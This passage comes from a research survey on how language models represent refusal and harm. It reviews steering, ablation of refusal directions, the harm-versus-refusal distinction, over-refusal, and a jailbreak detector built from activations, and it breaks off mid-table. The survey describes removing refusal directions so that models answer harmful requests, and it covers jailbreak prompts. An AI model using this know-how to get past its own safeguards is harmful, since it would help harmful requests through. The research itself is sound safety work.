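There is a general reason to expect other steering vectors to have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that nobody can recover a unique steering vector from a model's behaviour. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, and the later layers compute the reply from the first number alone. Steering with (3, 0) then produces exactly the same reply as steering with (3, 5), or with 3 and any other second number.

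For a small push, the change in a real model's output is roughly αJv. Here v is the steering vector, α is the strength of the push, and J is a table of how much each output score changes when each number in the activation changes. If the output ignores some vector v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv

Adding v₀ to the steering vector therefore makes no difference to the output, and there are infinitely many vectors of this kind to add.

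Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and formality, but not on refusal. In two models, adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector barely changed the measured trait. They also compared steering vectors from two methods and found similar effects even where the vectors had a cosine of −0.54, meaning they pointed in partly opposite directions. This second result is harder to interpret, because the effects might be similar if both vectors barely change the trait.

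Ablation is a stricter test than steering, because two vectors that are interchangeable for steering can behave quite differently when ablated. In the two-number model, ablating the direction of (3, 0) erased the difference between the requests at (3.5, 2) and (0.8, 2). Ablating the direction of (3, 5) leaves their first numbers at about 1.7 and −0.3, which preserves nearly three quarters of the original gap.

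The evidence suggests that a single direction can control whether a model refuses harmful requests, and that several different directions can each do this. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) used three statistical methods to extract directions from Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. One direction was enough to stop refusals of harmful requests or cause refusals of harmless ones, and using two, three or five at once added little. But the three methods yielded distinct directions that worked about equally well.

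### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions using gradient descent instead of averages. They kept the model fixed and adjusted a random vector step by step towards three properties: removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests, adding it should cause refusals of harmless ones, and removing it should leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

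In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, this search found vectors that controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better, with fewer side effects. Gemma 2 2B normally scores 55.8 on TruthfulQA. Removing the difference in means lowered the score to 47.8, while removing the vector found by the search lowered it only to 51.4. Across the models, the new vectors reduced this loss by about 40 percent on average. Part of the damage that Arditi and colleagues saw on TruthfulQA may therefore come from components of the difference in means that refusal doesn't require.

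They then searched for whole regions of refusal directions. Imagine three arrows that start in the corner of a room and run along its edges. Mixing them in any proportions, without reversing any of them, gives every arrow that points from the corner into the room. Such a region is a cone, and in general it consists of all the vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. The search adjusted the b's until the mixtures had the three properties as well as the b's themselves. A negative λ would push against refusal along one of the arrows, which is why the definition excludes it.

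Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, including pairs at right angles to each other. The search aimed for cones in which every direction controls refusal, but when they drew 256 vectors at random from each cone, more of them worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in the smaller models. Larger models may have more room for separate directions because they use more numbers to represent each token (5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B version).

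A search of this kind isn't limited to vectors the model uses by itself, so it can also find many others that control refusal when researchers intervene on them.

### Directions at right angles can share a mechanism

Five directions at right angles to each other may reflect fewer than five mechanisms. Removing one direction at a single point in the network leaves the activation's projection onto the others unchanged at that point, but it can change what later layers compute. Suppose one layer writes a number along the first direction and the next layer copies it along the second. Erasing the first direction then also empties the second, even though they are at right angles, because the next layer has nothing left to copy.

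Wollschläger and colleagues found this sort of dependence in Gemma 2 2B. They searched for a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn. Across 128 harmful requests, ablating either direction made the activations line up less strongly with the other in the later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. When they added this requirement to the search, they still found several refusal directions. Each new direction had less effect than the last, but all had more effect than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several independent directions together stopped more refusals than removing one, whereas removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers stopped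 no more than removing a single one.

That is the best evidence for more than one refusal mechanism, but the search still depended on the original difference-in-means vector. Wollschläger and colleagues intervened with that vector to produce the example replies used as targets, so every direction was optimized for the same targets. They accept that sharing these examples may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

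*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors from different methods act through interchangeable circuits when applied at the same layer. Many ways of steering a model may therefore rely on the same few computations.

### Refusals for reasons other than harm

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with harm, such as translating a document the user forgot to attach. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of requests. Some concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. Another consists of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

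In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines between about 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. New samples from the same category gave directions with cosines of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain the differences. The directions fell into two groups, one mainly about safety and the other about incomplete or impossible requests.

A cosine of 0.5 between two categories' directions could come from the method rather than from a shared refusal component. For 10 of the 11 categories, Joad and colleagues subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless requests. If the averages for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle. The angle between the two directions is then 60 degrees, and its cosine is 0.5.

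Steering gave much more uniform results. Joad and colleagues used 200 requests, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unaltered model refused half of each kind. At full strength, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of the harmful requests and 93 percent of the harmless ones. The one clear exception among the models was Qwen-7B, where the direction for incomplete requests left both rates near 50 percent.

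Any directions will look alike if researchers push until the model refuses nearly everything, so comparisons at weaker settings are more informative. At a strength of 30, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse 98 percent of harmful requests and 66 percent of harmless ones. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person took a strength of 60 to produce almost the same refusal rates, 100 and 66 percent. The second direction is weaker, but the tradeoff between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones is the same. This supports Joad and colleagues' description of a single control knob.

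The reasons Gemma gave for refusing changed with the steering direction. Steering along the direction for requests that treat it as a person made it refuse harmful requests by saying that it was an AI and could not act in the world. The direction for incomplete requests mostly made it say that it did not understand, and the safety directions mostly made it call the request wrong or illegal. This pattern was less consistent in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Still, Gemma could refuse to help with theft without mentioning harm, so steering that produces refusals need not work by strengthening an aim to avoid harm.

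Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions, as the two-number example suggests it can. On a pool of requests from all 11 categories, removing a direction computed from any single category eliminated at most 14 percent of Gemma's refusals, while removing one computed from a mixture of all the categories eliminated 81 percent. The categories therefore seem to share something that no single category's direction captures well.

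The small effects of single directions on the mixed pool are hard to reconcile with another result that Joad and colleagues report. Removing a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in several safety categories, while 30 to 50 percent of refusals in the other categories remained. They say their interventions test whether a direction is relevant but do not establish that it causes refusal.

To look for what the categories had in common, they used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into simpler components. For each category, they listed the 1,000 components, out of 16,384, most closely associated with refusal. Nearly 900 appeared on all 11 lists. Some of this overlap would occur anyway, because they compared every category with much the same harmless requests. The components that appeared on only a few lists often matched a particular style of refusal, such as legal disclaimers.

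The refusal direction doesn't control every kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues gave models harmless requests, such as comparing nuclear fission with nuclear fusion, along with an instruction to refuse everything. Ablating the direction that controlled refusals of harmful requests did not reliably stop these refusals. Even five directions taken from general refusals were not enough to control them fully. The ablation covered only the middle third of the layers, so later layers may have restored what it removed, but the same procedure was enough to stop refusals of harmful requests.

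### When the model refuses a harmless task

A model may refuse to translate a sentence about killing someone even though translating it is harmless. Such over-refusals help distinguish requests that only sound dangerous from those that are. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, compared over-refusals with refusals of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. They embedded sensitive or harmful text in tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis.

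In Maskey and colleagues' first test, ablating a general refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent, while refusals of ordinary harmless requests stayed at zero. In a second test, refusals of harmful requests fell from 65 to 20 percent and over-refusals from 55 to 25 percent. Maskey and colleagues stress that correct refusals fell by 45 points and mistaken ones by only 30. The gap is smaller in relative terms, with drops of about 69 and 55 percent. This difference is suggestive at best, because the results come from single runs and the main data include only 48 over-refusals.

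Their stronger evidence is that the activations for over-refusals stayed close to those for answered requests of the same task and did not gather in one region with the harmful requests. A method that used a different adjustment for each task cut over-refusals from 55 percent to zero and left refusals of harmful requests at 30 percent. In a larger set of requests, the model wrongly refused 37 percent of translation tasks but less than 1 percent of tasks that asked it to shuffle the words of a sentence.

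The difference between the two kinds of refusal was much smaller in other models than in Llama. For each model, Maskey and colleagues calculated the share of variation among the directions for different tasks that a single direction could capture. In Llama, one direction captured 80 percent for harmful requests and 47 percent for over-refusals. The figures were 79 and 75 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, and 74 and 67 percent in Gemma-3-4B. Over-refusal may have its own task-dependent structure in Llama but not much of one in models generally.

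### Has anyone located an objective?

If many directions control refusal, adding and removing one of them can't establish that it is *the* objective, even if this has the expected effects on refusal, because another vector could have the same effects. There is even less reason to interpret the vector as meaning "avoid harm", because vectors with the same effect on refusal can differ in everything else they contain.

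This doesn't rule out an objective. An objective in a network could occupy several dimensions, or many directions could act on one state that researchers have not yet isolated, just as a dial, a remote control and a phone can all change the same thermostat setting. The shared components that Joad and colleagues found are compatible with this. To support the claim that there is an objective, though, researchers would have to identify what the different directions have in common and show that it determines what the model works to bring about.

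The clearest effect the directions share so far is that adding them makes the model more likely to refuse. If adding a direction strengthened an aim to avoid harm, the model should refuse more harmful requests but not more harmless ones, unless it also came to see those as harmful. The steering experiments produced refusals of both kinds of request, and Gemma's remark about yoga doesn't settle whether its view of the request had changed. The model might instead aim at refusal itself. But none of these studies tested whether it would return to refusing after it had started to comply, and removing the direction doesn't always stop a model from refusing when it is told to.

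The independent refusal directions found by Wollschläger and colleagues make the question even harder to answer. If the directions are separate mechanisms, refusal may result from several learned responses that happen to produce similar replies, much as Belrose and Pope would expect. If they all feed into one mechanism, that mechanism could be an objective, but it could equally be the last step before the model writes "I cannot". Choosing between these possibilities requires experiments that change the model's judgement of harm without changing its readiness to refuse, and experiments that do the reverse. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction makes such experiments possible.

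## Experiments that separate judging harm from refusing

A chat model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so an internal state that tracks harm will nearly always track refusal too. Harmfulness and refusal diverge only when the model mistakenly answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Zhao and colleagues studied such mistakes in chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

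The models refused far fewer harmful requests when the chat template tokens after the request were deleted, even though the requests were the same. Refusal therefore seemed to be produced partly at those tokens, after the model had processed the whole request. For this reason, the experiments compared activations at the instruction token with activations at the decision token.

### Four kinds of request

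Zhao and colleagues gave the model plainly worded harmful and harmless requests. The requests it handled as intended formed two reference clusters, one of refused harmful requests and one of answered harmless requests. At each layer, they measured which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, which were the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused.

When a model answers a harmful request, the activation at a token position should resemble those for other harmful requests if the position mainly encodes harm, or those for other requests the model answers if it mainly encodes what the model is about to do.

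At the instruction token, the requests that the model handled wrongly grouped by whether they were harmful. Harmful requests that it answered lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the cluster of answered harmless requests. At the decision token, the same requests grouped by whether the model refused them. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template tokens after the request and the last few tokens of the request. The instruction token was the only one where both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model.

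Zhao and colleagues found a similar split for jailbreak prompts, which are requests disguised or reworded to get past a model's refusals. These prompts generally suppressed the refusal signal at the decision token, but some kinds left a strong harm signal at the instruction token. The researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by its harm signal alone. On jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, it was right 75 percent of the time with Qwen2's activations, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter model from Meta. Qwen2's activations therefore often contained the information that a request was harmful even when the model answered it.

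Zhao and colleagues raise another explanation for the grouping at the decision token. The model may still be sorting requests by harm there but misclassifying some of them. It would then answer a harmful request because it has classified the request as harmless, and the activation would reflect the same error. The correct grouping at the instruction token doesn't rule this out, because the classification could change over the next few tokens.

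The grouping at the instruction token could simply reflect which token comes last, since activations there depend partly on that token. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that the harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, all end in a full stop, while the harmless requests in Alpaca almost never do. Punctuation alone therefore separates the two collections almost perfectly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, a harmfulness direction read at the instruction token mostly tracked which token ended the request. To avoid this problem, Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before fitting any directions. Another safeguard is to add the direction to a model's activations and see what changes, since there is no obvious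 reason that a direction tracking only full stops would change the model's judgments of harm.

### The reply-inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the models refuse it, so ordinary steering cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a model would answer with one word if it recognised harm and the opposite word if it refused.

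Zhao and colleagues placed each request in a sentence such as "User wants to make a cake" and then asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" They told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" typically opens a helpful reply, while "No" is closer to the wording of a refusal, so the model must use the agreeable word to label a request harmful and the negative word to label it harmless.

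They tried this with harmless and harmful requests. For the harmful ones, they subtracted the harmfulness direction to see whether the model would start treating them as harmless.

| Request in the question | Answer without steering | After steering along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
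| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

For the cake, the model initially answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", as it should if the model now treats the cake as dangerous. If the direction were only another trigger for refusal, adding it should have left the "No" in place or strengthened it. Adding the refusal direction generally leaves the answer at "No", but it should have changed the answer to "Certainly" if it represented "this request is harmful".

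The cake example alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since the model would have answered "No" anyway and the direction may have had no effect. The bomb example is more informative because adding the direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which in this task means that the request could not cause harm. A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. This result also answers Zhao and colleagues' own objection to the clustering evidence, because the signal at the decision token pushes the model towards negative words even when those words deny the harm.

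When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, the models refused them, so the direction does not simply make models more likely to agree. A change in the models' assessment of harm would explain both the refusals and the "Certainly" answers.

When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector to Gemma 7B, it declined to list the benefits of yoga and gave danger as the reason. This reply doesn't show whether the model had come to treat yoga as harmful. Zhao and colleagues did not test Gemma, but in the models they did test, adding the refusal direction mostly did not change whether they judged harmless requests to be harmful. So the vector more likely triggered the refusal, and Gemma then wrote a reason to fit it.

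### Is "No" a refusal?

When Zhao and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a model that says "No" is answering the question rather than refusing. If the refusal direction controls refusal, the reader argued, adding it should have made the model decline to answer.

Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction does. They suspect that fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse with certain words, and that the direction mostly makes those words more likely, though their meaning depends on the context. If the prompt did not require "Certainly" or "No", they expected the model to sometimes decline to answer and sometimes say something like "No".

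This is a weaker claim than the name "refusal direction" suggests. The two-word format makes it hard to know how much weaker, because a model pushed to decline can do so only by ignoring its instructions. The direction could represent declining and produce "No" only because the format leaves no better option.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, built their directions from whole replies, which makes their work a useful comparison. They used pairs of opposing instructions to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either comply or refuse, and other pairs to make it classify requests as safe or unsafe, then averaged activations over the tokens of the replies. On harmful requests, Qwen's activations lay well towards the refusal end of the compliance direction, while those of s1.1-7B, a reasoning model made by further training Qwen on science problems and puzzles, lay well towards the compliance end.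 When Yong and Bach asked s1.1-7B and similar reasoning models whether such requests were safe, the models correctly called 95 to 99 percent of them unsafe. A model's readiness to comply can therefore change while its classification of harm stays the same. These measurements don't show whether shifting a model's activations along the compliance direction would make it decline a question about harm, so the reader's objection remains open.

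### A replication with mixed results

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the reply-inversion test on two newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those runs did not include random directions for comparison, so they could not show whether the flips had anything to do with harm.

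Reblitz-Richardson later ran the missing control on the Llama model (*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, 2026). It used 100 items and compared the harmfulness direction with 20 random directions of the same size. The added vectors were half as long as the activation in one run and equally long in the other. This time the harmfulness direction flipped no replies at either strength. Before anything was added, the margin between the two answers averaged −1.8, where a negative number favours "safe". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the margin by −2.1 at the lower strength and −2.6 at the higher one, so the model became more inclined to call the requests safe.

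The random directions moved the margins towards zero and flipped many of the close cases. At the 95th percentile, they flipped 61 percent of those cases at the lower strength and 83 percent at the higher one. Counting flips at these strengths therefore reveals little about any particular direction, and Reblitz-Richardson calls the control failed. A separate problem is that the harmfulness direction pushed every margin the wrong way, towards "safe". A general disturbance would explain scattered answers, but not a consistent shift.

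This does not overturn the original experiment. Zhao and colleagues tested earlier Llama models, and a steering vector as long as the activation is a very strong intervention. But the effect may depend on the model and the steering strength. Reblitz-Richardson now bases the causal claim on the Qwen result, which is suggestive at best because nobody has repeated it with random directions of matched size. Even in the Qwen experiment, two thirds of the replies stayed the same.

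The pattern in the table is better evidence. Adding and subtracting the harmfulness direction had opposite effects, and the refusal direction had different effects from both. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern in several models. Yong and Bach's measurements also suggest that judging harm and complying are separate. The original test would be more convincing if it used moderate strengths and many random directions.

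### Why the cosine can be 0.16 or 0.977

Researchers often cite a low cosine as evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate, but the value can depend on where the refusal direction is read. Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama 2. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction read further downstream, but 0.977 when both directions came from the instruction token.

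The way the two directions were built nearly guarantees the high cosine between them. A harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, and a refusal direction comes from comparing requests the model refuses with requests it answers. If a model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one, both comparisons would use the same groups. At the same token and layer, they would then give the same vector, so the cosine would be 1.

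The cosine can be this high even when the groups differ somewhat. Imagine 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and a model that refuses 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. Suppose that the activation at the instruction token holds only information about harm, so it is (1, 0) for every harmful request and (0, 0) for every harmless one. The refused requests average (0.9, 0) and the answered ones average (0.1, 0), which gives

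refusal direction = (0.9, 0) − (0.1, 0) = (0.8, 0)

harmfulness direction = (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0)

At the instruction token, the "refusal direction" is the same as the harmfulness direction, and nothing there represents refusal. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the conclusion that refusal reads harm at that token as close to a tautology.

Suppose that the decision token keeps a fifth of the harm signal in its first number, and that its second number is 1 if the model is going to refuse and 0 if it isn't. The refused requests average (0.18, 1) and the answered ones average (0.02, 0). The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (0.16, 1). Its cosine with the harmfulness direction from the other token is about 0.16, although the same requests gave a cosine of 1 when both directions came from one token.

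A low cosine between directions read at different positions doesn't prove that they represent two concepts either, because a model could represent one concept differently at different tokens. Llorente-Saguer compared a direction read across the tokens of the whole prompt with one read at the decision token. Both were computed from harmful and harmless requests at the same layer, yet they were about 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of about 0.3). Removing the decision-token direction made the requests considerably harder to tell apart at the decision token, but hardly any harder to tell apart across the whole prompt. That direction is built in the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so the angle might reflect the difference between harm and refusal. It might also reflect two encodings of harm, and Llorente-Saguer says the measurements cannot determine which.

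The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B it peaks around layer 12 and drops in the late layers. A single cosine is therefore hard to interpret without the layer, token positions and groups of requests used to compute it. The mistakes that Zhao and colleagues collected are more useful because they are cases where harmfulness and refusal don't match. Steering is more useful still because it shows what each direction does.

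### Many kinds of harm, one way of refusing

Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) also finds variety in harmfulness directions. It defines a separate direction for each of 55 subcategories of harm, but with only 10 prompts per subcategory, some of the differences may be noise. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* follows such directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They do not converge on one direction, but they occupy a shared, structured region.

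We would expect this if the harm signals described requests and the refusal signal controlled the reply. Fraud and violence are harmful in different ways, but a model can turn down both with the same words. The result fits less well with the idea that the model applies a single standard of harm to every request. Zhao and colleagues speculate that this could help explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model to accept unsafe requests in one area makes it behave unsafely in others. Training may alter the refusal signal that many categories share while leaving the more specific harm signals unchanged. They leave this idea for future work.

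They did test how the harm signal changes when further training teaches a model to accept harmful instructions. The training changed the model's replies but left the harm signal largely unchanged. Llorente-Saguer reports a similar result for small chat models from four families whose refusal direction had been removed from the weights. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It differed by at most 0.003 between the altered and original models.

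Much of this signal also predates refusal training. In three of the four model families, Llorente-Saguer took a direction from the base model, which had only learned to predict text, and used it in the chat model with almost no loss of accuracy. In Gemma 3, the two models' directions were 73 degrees apart and the base model's direction worked noticeably worse, though the chat model's own direction still separated the requests well. On a teleological view of content, this origin in text prediction supports a descriptive reading.

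*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* reports that directions from late in pretraining steered the finished chat model only modestly, while directions from any later stage steered it much more effectively. Later training may have connected the harm signal more tightly to refusal, or the later directions may match the finished model's activations better.

### The harmfulness direction as a belief

On the evidence so far, the harmfulness direction behaves much more like a belief, which is supposed to match the world, than like a desire, which the world is supposed to match. It reflects whether a request is harmful even when the model wrongly refuses or complies, and changing it changes the model's answer to a direct question about harm. It also survives training that reverses the model's behaviour, as a belief should, since the training doesn't make the requests any less harmful.

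A lasting harmfulness signal is not enough for a desire, which also has to dispose the model to do something about the situation. After the fine-tuning, the signal is still there but the model helps anyway, so that last result doesn't show that an aim to avoid harm persists once the model has started to comply. If there was such an aim, the fine-tuning either removed it or disconnected it, and that change did not happen in the harmfulness direction.

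The evidence that the direction is a belief is still incomplete. Of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for beliefs, it does well on accuracy. There is some evidence that the model uses the direction, which is the second condition, though the Llama replication weakens that evidence. Uniformity is doubtful because the directions differ between kinds of harm. These experiments barely test coherence, which would require checking, for example, whether a model that registers a plan as harmful also registers its steps as harmful.

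A belief should also respond to evidence. Yong and Bach observed that when a reasoning model invents an innocent purpose for a harmful request, its perceived-harmfulness signal weakens. This looks like updating, although the model made up the evidence. A cleaner test would keep the request fixed, add facts that make it more or less dangerous, and check whether the signal strengthens or weakens accordingly.

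### Does it also give an order?

Adding the harmfulness direction makes a model refuse, which suggests that the direction may be a pushmi-pullyu representation, one that both describes a situation and directs a response to it. A hen's food call, for example, both signals food and summons her chicks. On this reading, the harmfulness direction would mean something like "this is harmful, so refuse", with no separate step between the judgment and the refusal.

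In Zhao and colleagues' data, models sometimes answer a request that they register as harmful, which counts against this reading because the description can occur without the response. This is not decisive, because a chick can also ignore its mother's call. Models whose refusal direction had been removed provide slightly stronger evidence. They could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost exactly as well as before, even though they had lost a mechanism that turns requests down.

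Deleting the tokens that follow the request at the end of the chat template made the models refuse far less often. Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the deletion cannot have affected the activation at the instruction token, and the harm signal there must have stayed the same. The signal evidently needs something later in the sequence to turn it into a refusal. A defender of the pushmi-pullyu reading could reply that the signal is still an order, but that without those tokens the model may not recognize that it is its turn to speak and so may not act on the order.

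The reply-inversion test is harder to explain away. The harmfulness direction leads to "I cannot" when the user asks for help and to "Certainly" when the user asks whether the request could cause harm. Unlike a pushmi-pullyu signal, which is tied to one kind of response, a belief can serve different tasks. A person who believes a mushroom is poisonous will refuse to eat it but say "yes" when asked if it is poisonous. The harmfulness direction seems to work the same way, at least in the models where the test succeeds.

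The harmfulness direction is therefore better read as a descriptive signal with a strong habitual response. That reading has less support where reply inversion fails, as it did in the controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B. Even on the pushmi-pullyu reading, the direction would not qualify as an objective, because triggering a fixed response is not the same as determining what outcome the model works towards.

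### Can the refusal signal go unsatisfied?

The refusal direction fits the other side of the distinction better. At the decision token, it tracks whether the model is about to refuse, and adding it makes the model more likely to refuse. A passive record of the coming reply would also track refusal, but adding it would not change the reply. In a model that learned by predicting text, "forecast" and "command" may describe the same state, but either way its function is to produce a certain kind of reply.

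The refusal direction seems to encode a fairly narrow instruction. Adding it can make a model deny that a bomb could cause harm, which should not happen if the instruction were "prevent harm". "Decline this request" fits the refusals of harmless requests, and "respond in the negative" also fits the "No" answers. All of the steering results can be described without mentioning consequences outside the conversation.

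Commands and desires are both satisfied when the world matches them, but desires tend to persist when it doesn't. If the refusal signal were a desire, it should sometimes stay active while the model complies, and should push the model back towards refusing.

When a model answers a harmful request, the clusters show little sign of a remaining push towards refusal, because its activation at the decision token groups with those of other answered requests. This is weak evidence, since the decision token comes immediately before the reply and leaves almost no opportunity for the signal and the behaviour to differ. Sorting activations by the nearest cluster also hides weaker signals. A request could produce a substantial push towards refusal and still count as answered if the push towards answering were stronger.

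On their project page, Zhao and colleagues say that training models to accept harmful requests barely changed the models' internal "beliefs" about both refusal and harm, though the paper's abstract makes this claim only for harm. If it also holds for refusal, a refusal signal can remain in a model that no longer refuses.

A refusal signal that stayed active after refusal was blocked would meet only half of the test for a desire. The signal would also have to lead the model to refuse in some other way, for instance by breaking off a harmful answer partway through. So far, the evidence supports describing the signal as a command that takes effect when the rest of the network carries it out, but not yet as an aim that the model pursues when something gets in the way.

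An experiment could track the harmfulness and refusal signals through a reply that has already begun to comply. *HARC* moves towards this by extending both directions to the tokens of the reply, on the hypothesis that a model may still detect harm after its initial refusal signal has failed. If the harmfulness signal stayed high while the refusal signal stayed low, the model would be detecting harm throughout the reply without stopping.

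## Tracing what the refusal decision reads

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so something must determine whether that representation leads to a refusal. Steering and ablation show what happens when researchers alter a signal, but they don't show what the refusal decision normally depends on. It could depend on harmfulness alone, on a broader representation of right and wrong, or mostly on other features of the request.

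### Swapping activations between matched requests

Interchange patching starts with two requests that differ as little as possible except in the property of interest. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's example pairs, one request asks for help embezzling an employer's funds and the other asks for help handling the same funds honestly. A researcher runs the model on both requests and records the activations, then reruns it on one request with an activation replaced by one from the other request. If this moves the model towards the reply it would give to the other request, the reply depends on something in that activation.

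The researcher can also swap only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace, which is a set of directions together with all their combinations. If x is the activation on the current request, y is the activation on its twin, and P keeps only the part of a vector inside the subspace, then

x' = x + P(y − x)

transfer = effect of the restricted swap / effect of the full swap

Suppose the activation is (4, 2) on the harmful request and (1, 1) on the harmless one, and later layers compute a refusal score by adding the first number to three times the second. The scores are 10 and 4, so a full swap lowers the harmful request's score by 6. Swapping only the first number gives (1, 2) and lowers the score by 3, to 7, so the transfer is 0.5. Each number accounts for half of the effect, even though the first differs three times as much between the requests as the second does.

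*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a restricted swap can mislead. For example, the first number in a two-number activation might differ between two requests without affecting the reply, while the second affects the reply but is always 0. If the activations are (2, 0) and (0, 0), a full swap doesn't change the reply. But swapping only the part along the diagonal (1, 1) turns (2, 0) into (1, −1). The second number now has a value it never normally takes, so the reply changes, and the diagonal looks important even though the model never uses it.

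One warning sign is that swapping part of an activation has more effect than swapping all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an experiment in which swapping one direction reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 140.7 percent, while swapping the entire activation reduced it by 123.6 percent.

### What Olmo 3 learns before and after refusal training

Reblitz-Richardson used this method mainly on Olmo 3 7B. Its developers release versions from many stages of training, so researchers can check when the model acquires its moral knowledge and when it acquires its refusal direction.

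To find the moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson compared morally loaded texts with neutral ones from three collections, covering everyday choices, fables and short moral statements. The three differences in means span a "moral subspace". The cosine between this subspace and its form at the end of pretraining rose from 0.869 early in pretraining to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and later training hardly moved it.

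The refusal direction developed differently. Reblitz-Richardson used harmful and harmless requests to compute a possible precursor in the base model, but its cosine with the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155. That is about twice what random directions with similar statistics would reach, so the precursor is weak but probably real. The precursor became more stable over the last part of pretraining but did not move closer to the refusal direction.

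Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 exaggerates the difference, because the first figure compares two stages of pretraining and the second compares the base model with the chat model. The base-to-chat figure for the moral subspace is 0.757. Another difference is that Reblitz-Richardson read the moral subspace from ordinary text but the refusal direction from the decision token, which is part of the chat template. A base model has had little reason to learn what that token means, so chat training might rotate any direction found there.

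Independent work supports the same conclusion, though. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al., 2025) compared base and chat models from several families. The truthfulness direction was very similar before and after chat training, and the base model's version could still steer the chat model. The refusal direction differed, and the base model's version was poor at steering the chat model.

A model can also have knowledge that doesn't affect its response. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that probes could detect politically sensitive content in the activations of Yi, a Chinese model, although Yi did not censor its answers at all. The paper's explanation is that later training connects existing knowledge to a response, and that Yi's developers never trained this connection.

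### How much moral knowledge reaches the refusal decision

For the patching experiment, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of requests and measured two projections at the decision token, one onto the refusal direction and one onto a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements. The swaps covered progressively more of the moral content, from 1 dimension to 16.

| Dimensions swapped | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal |
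|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

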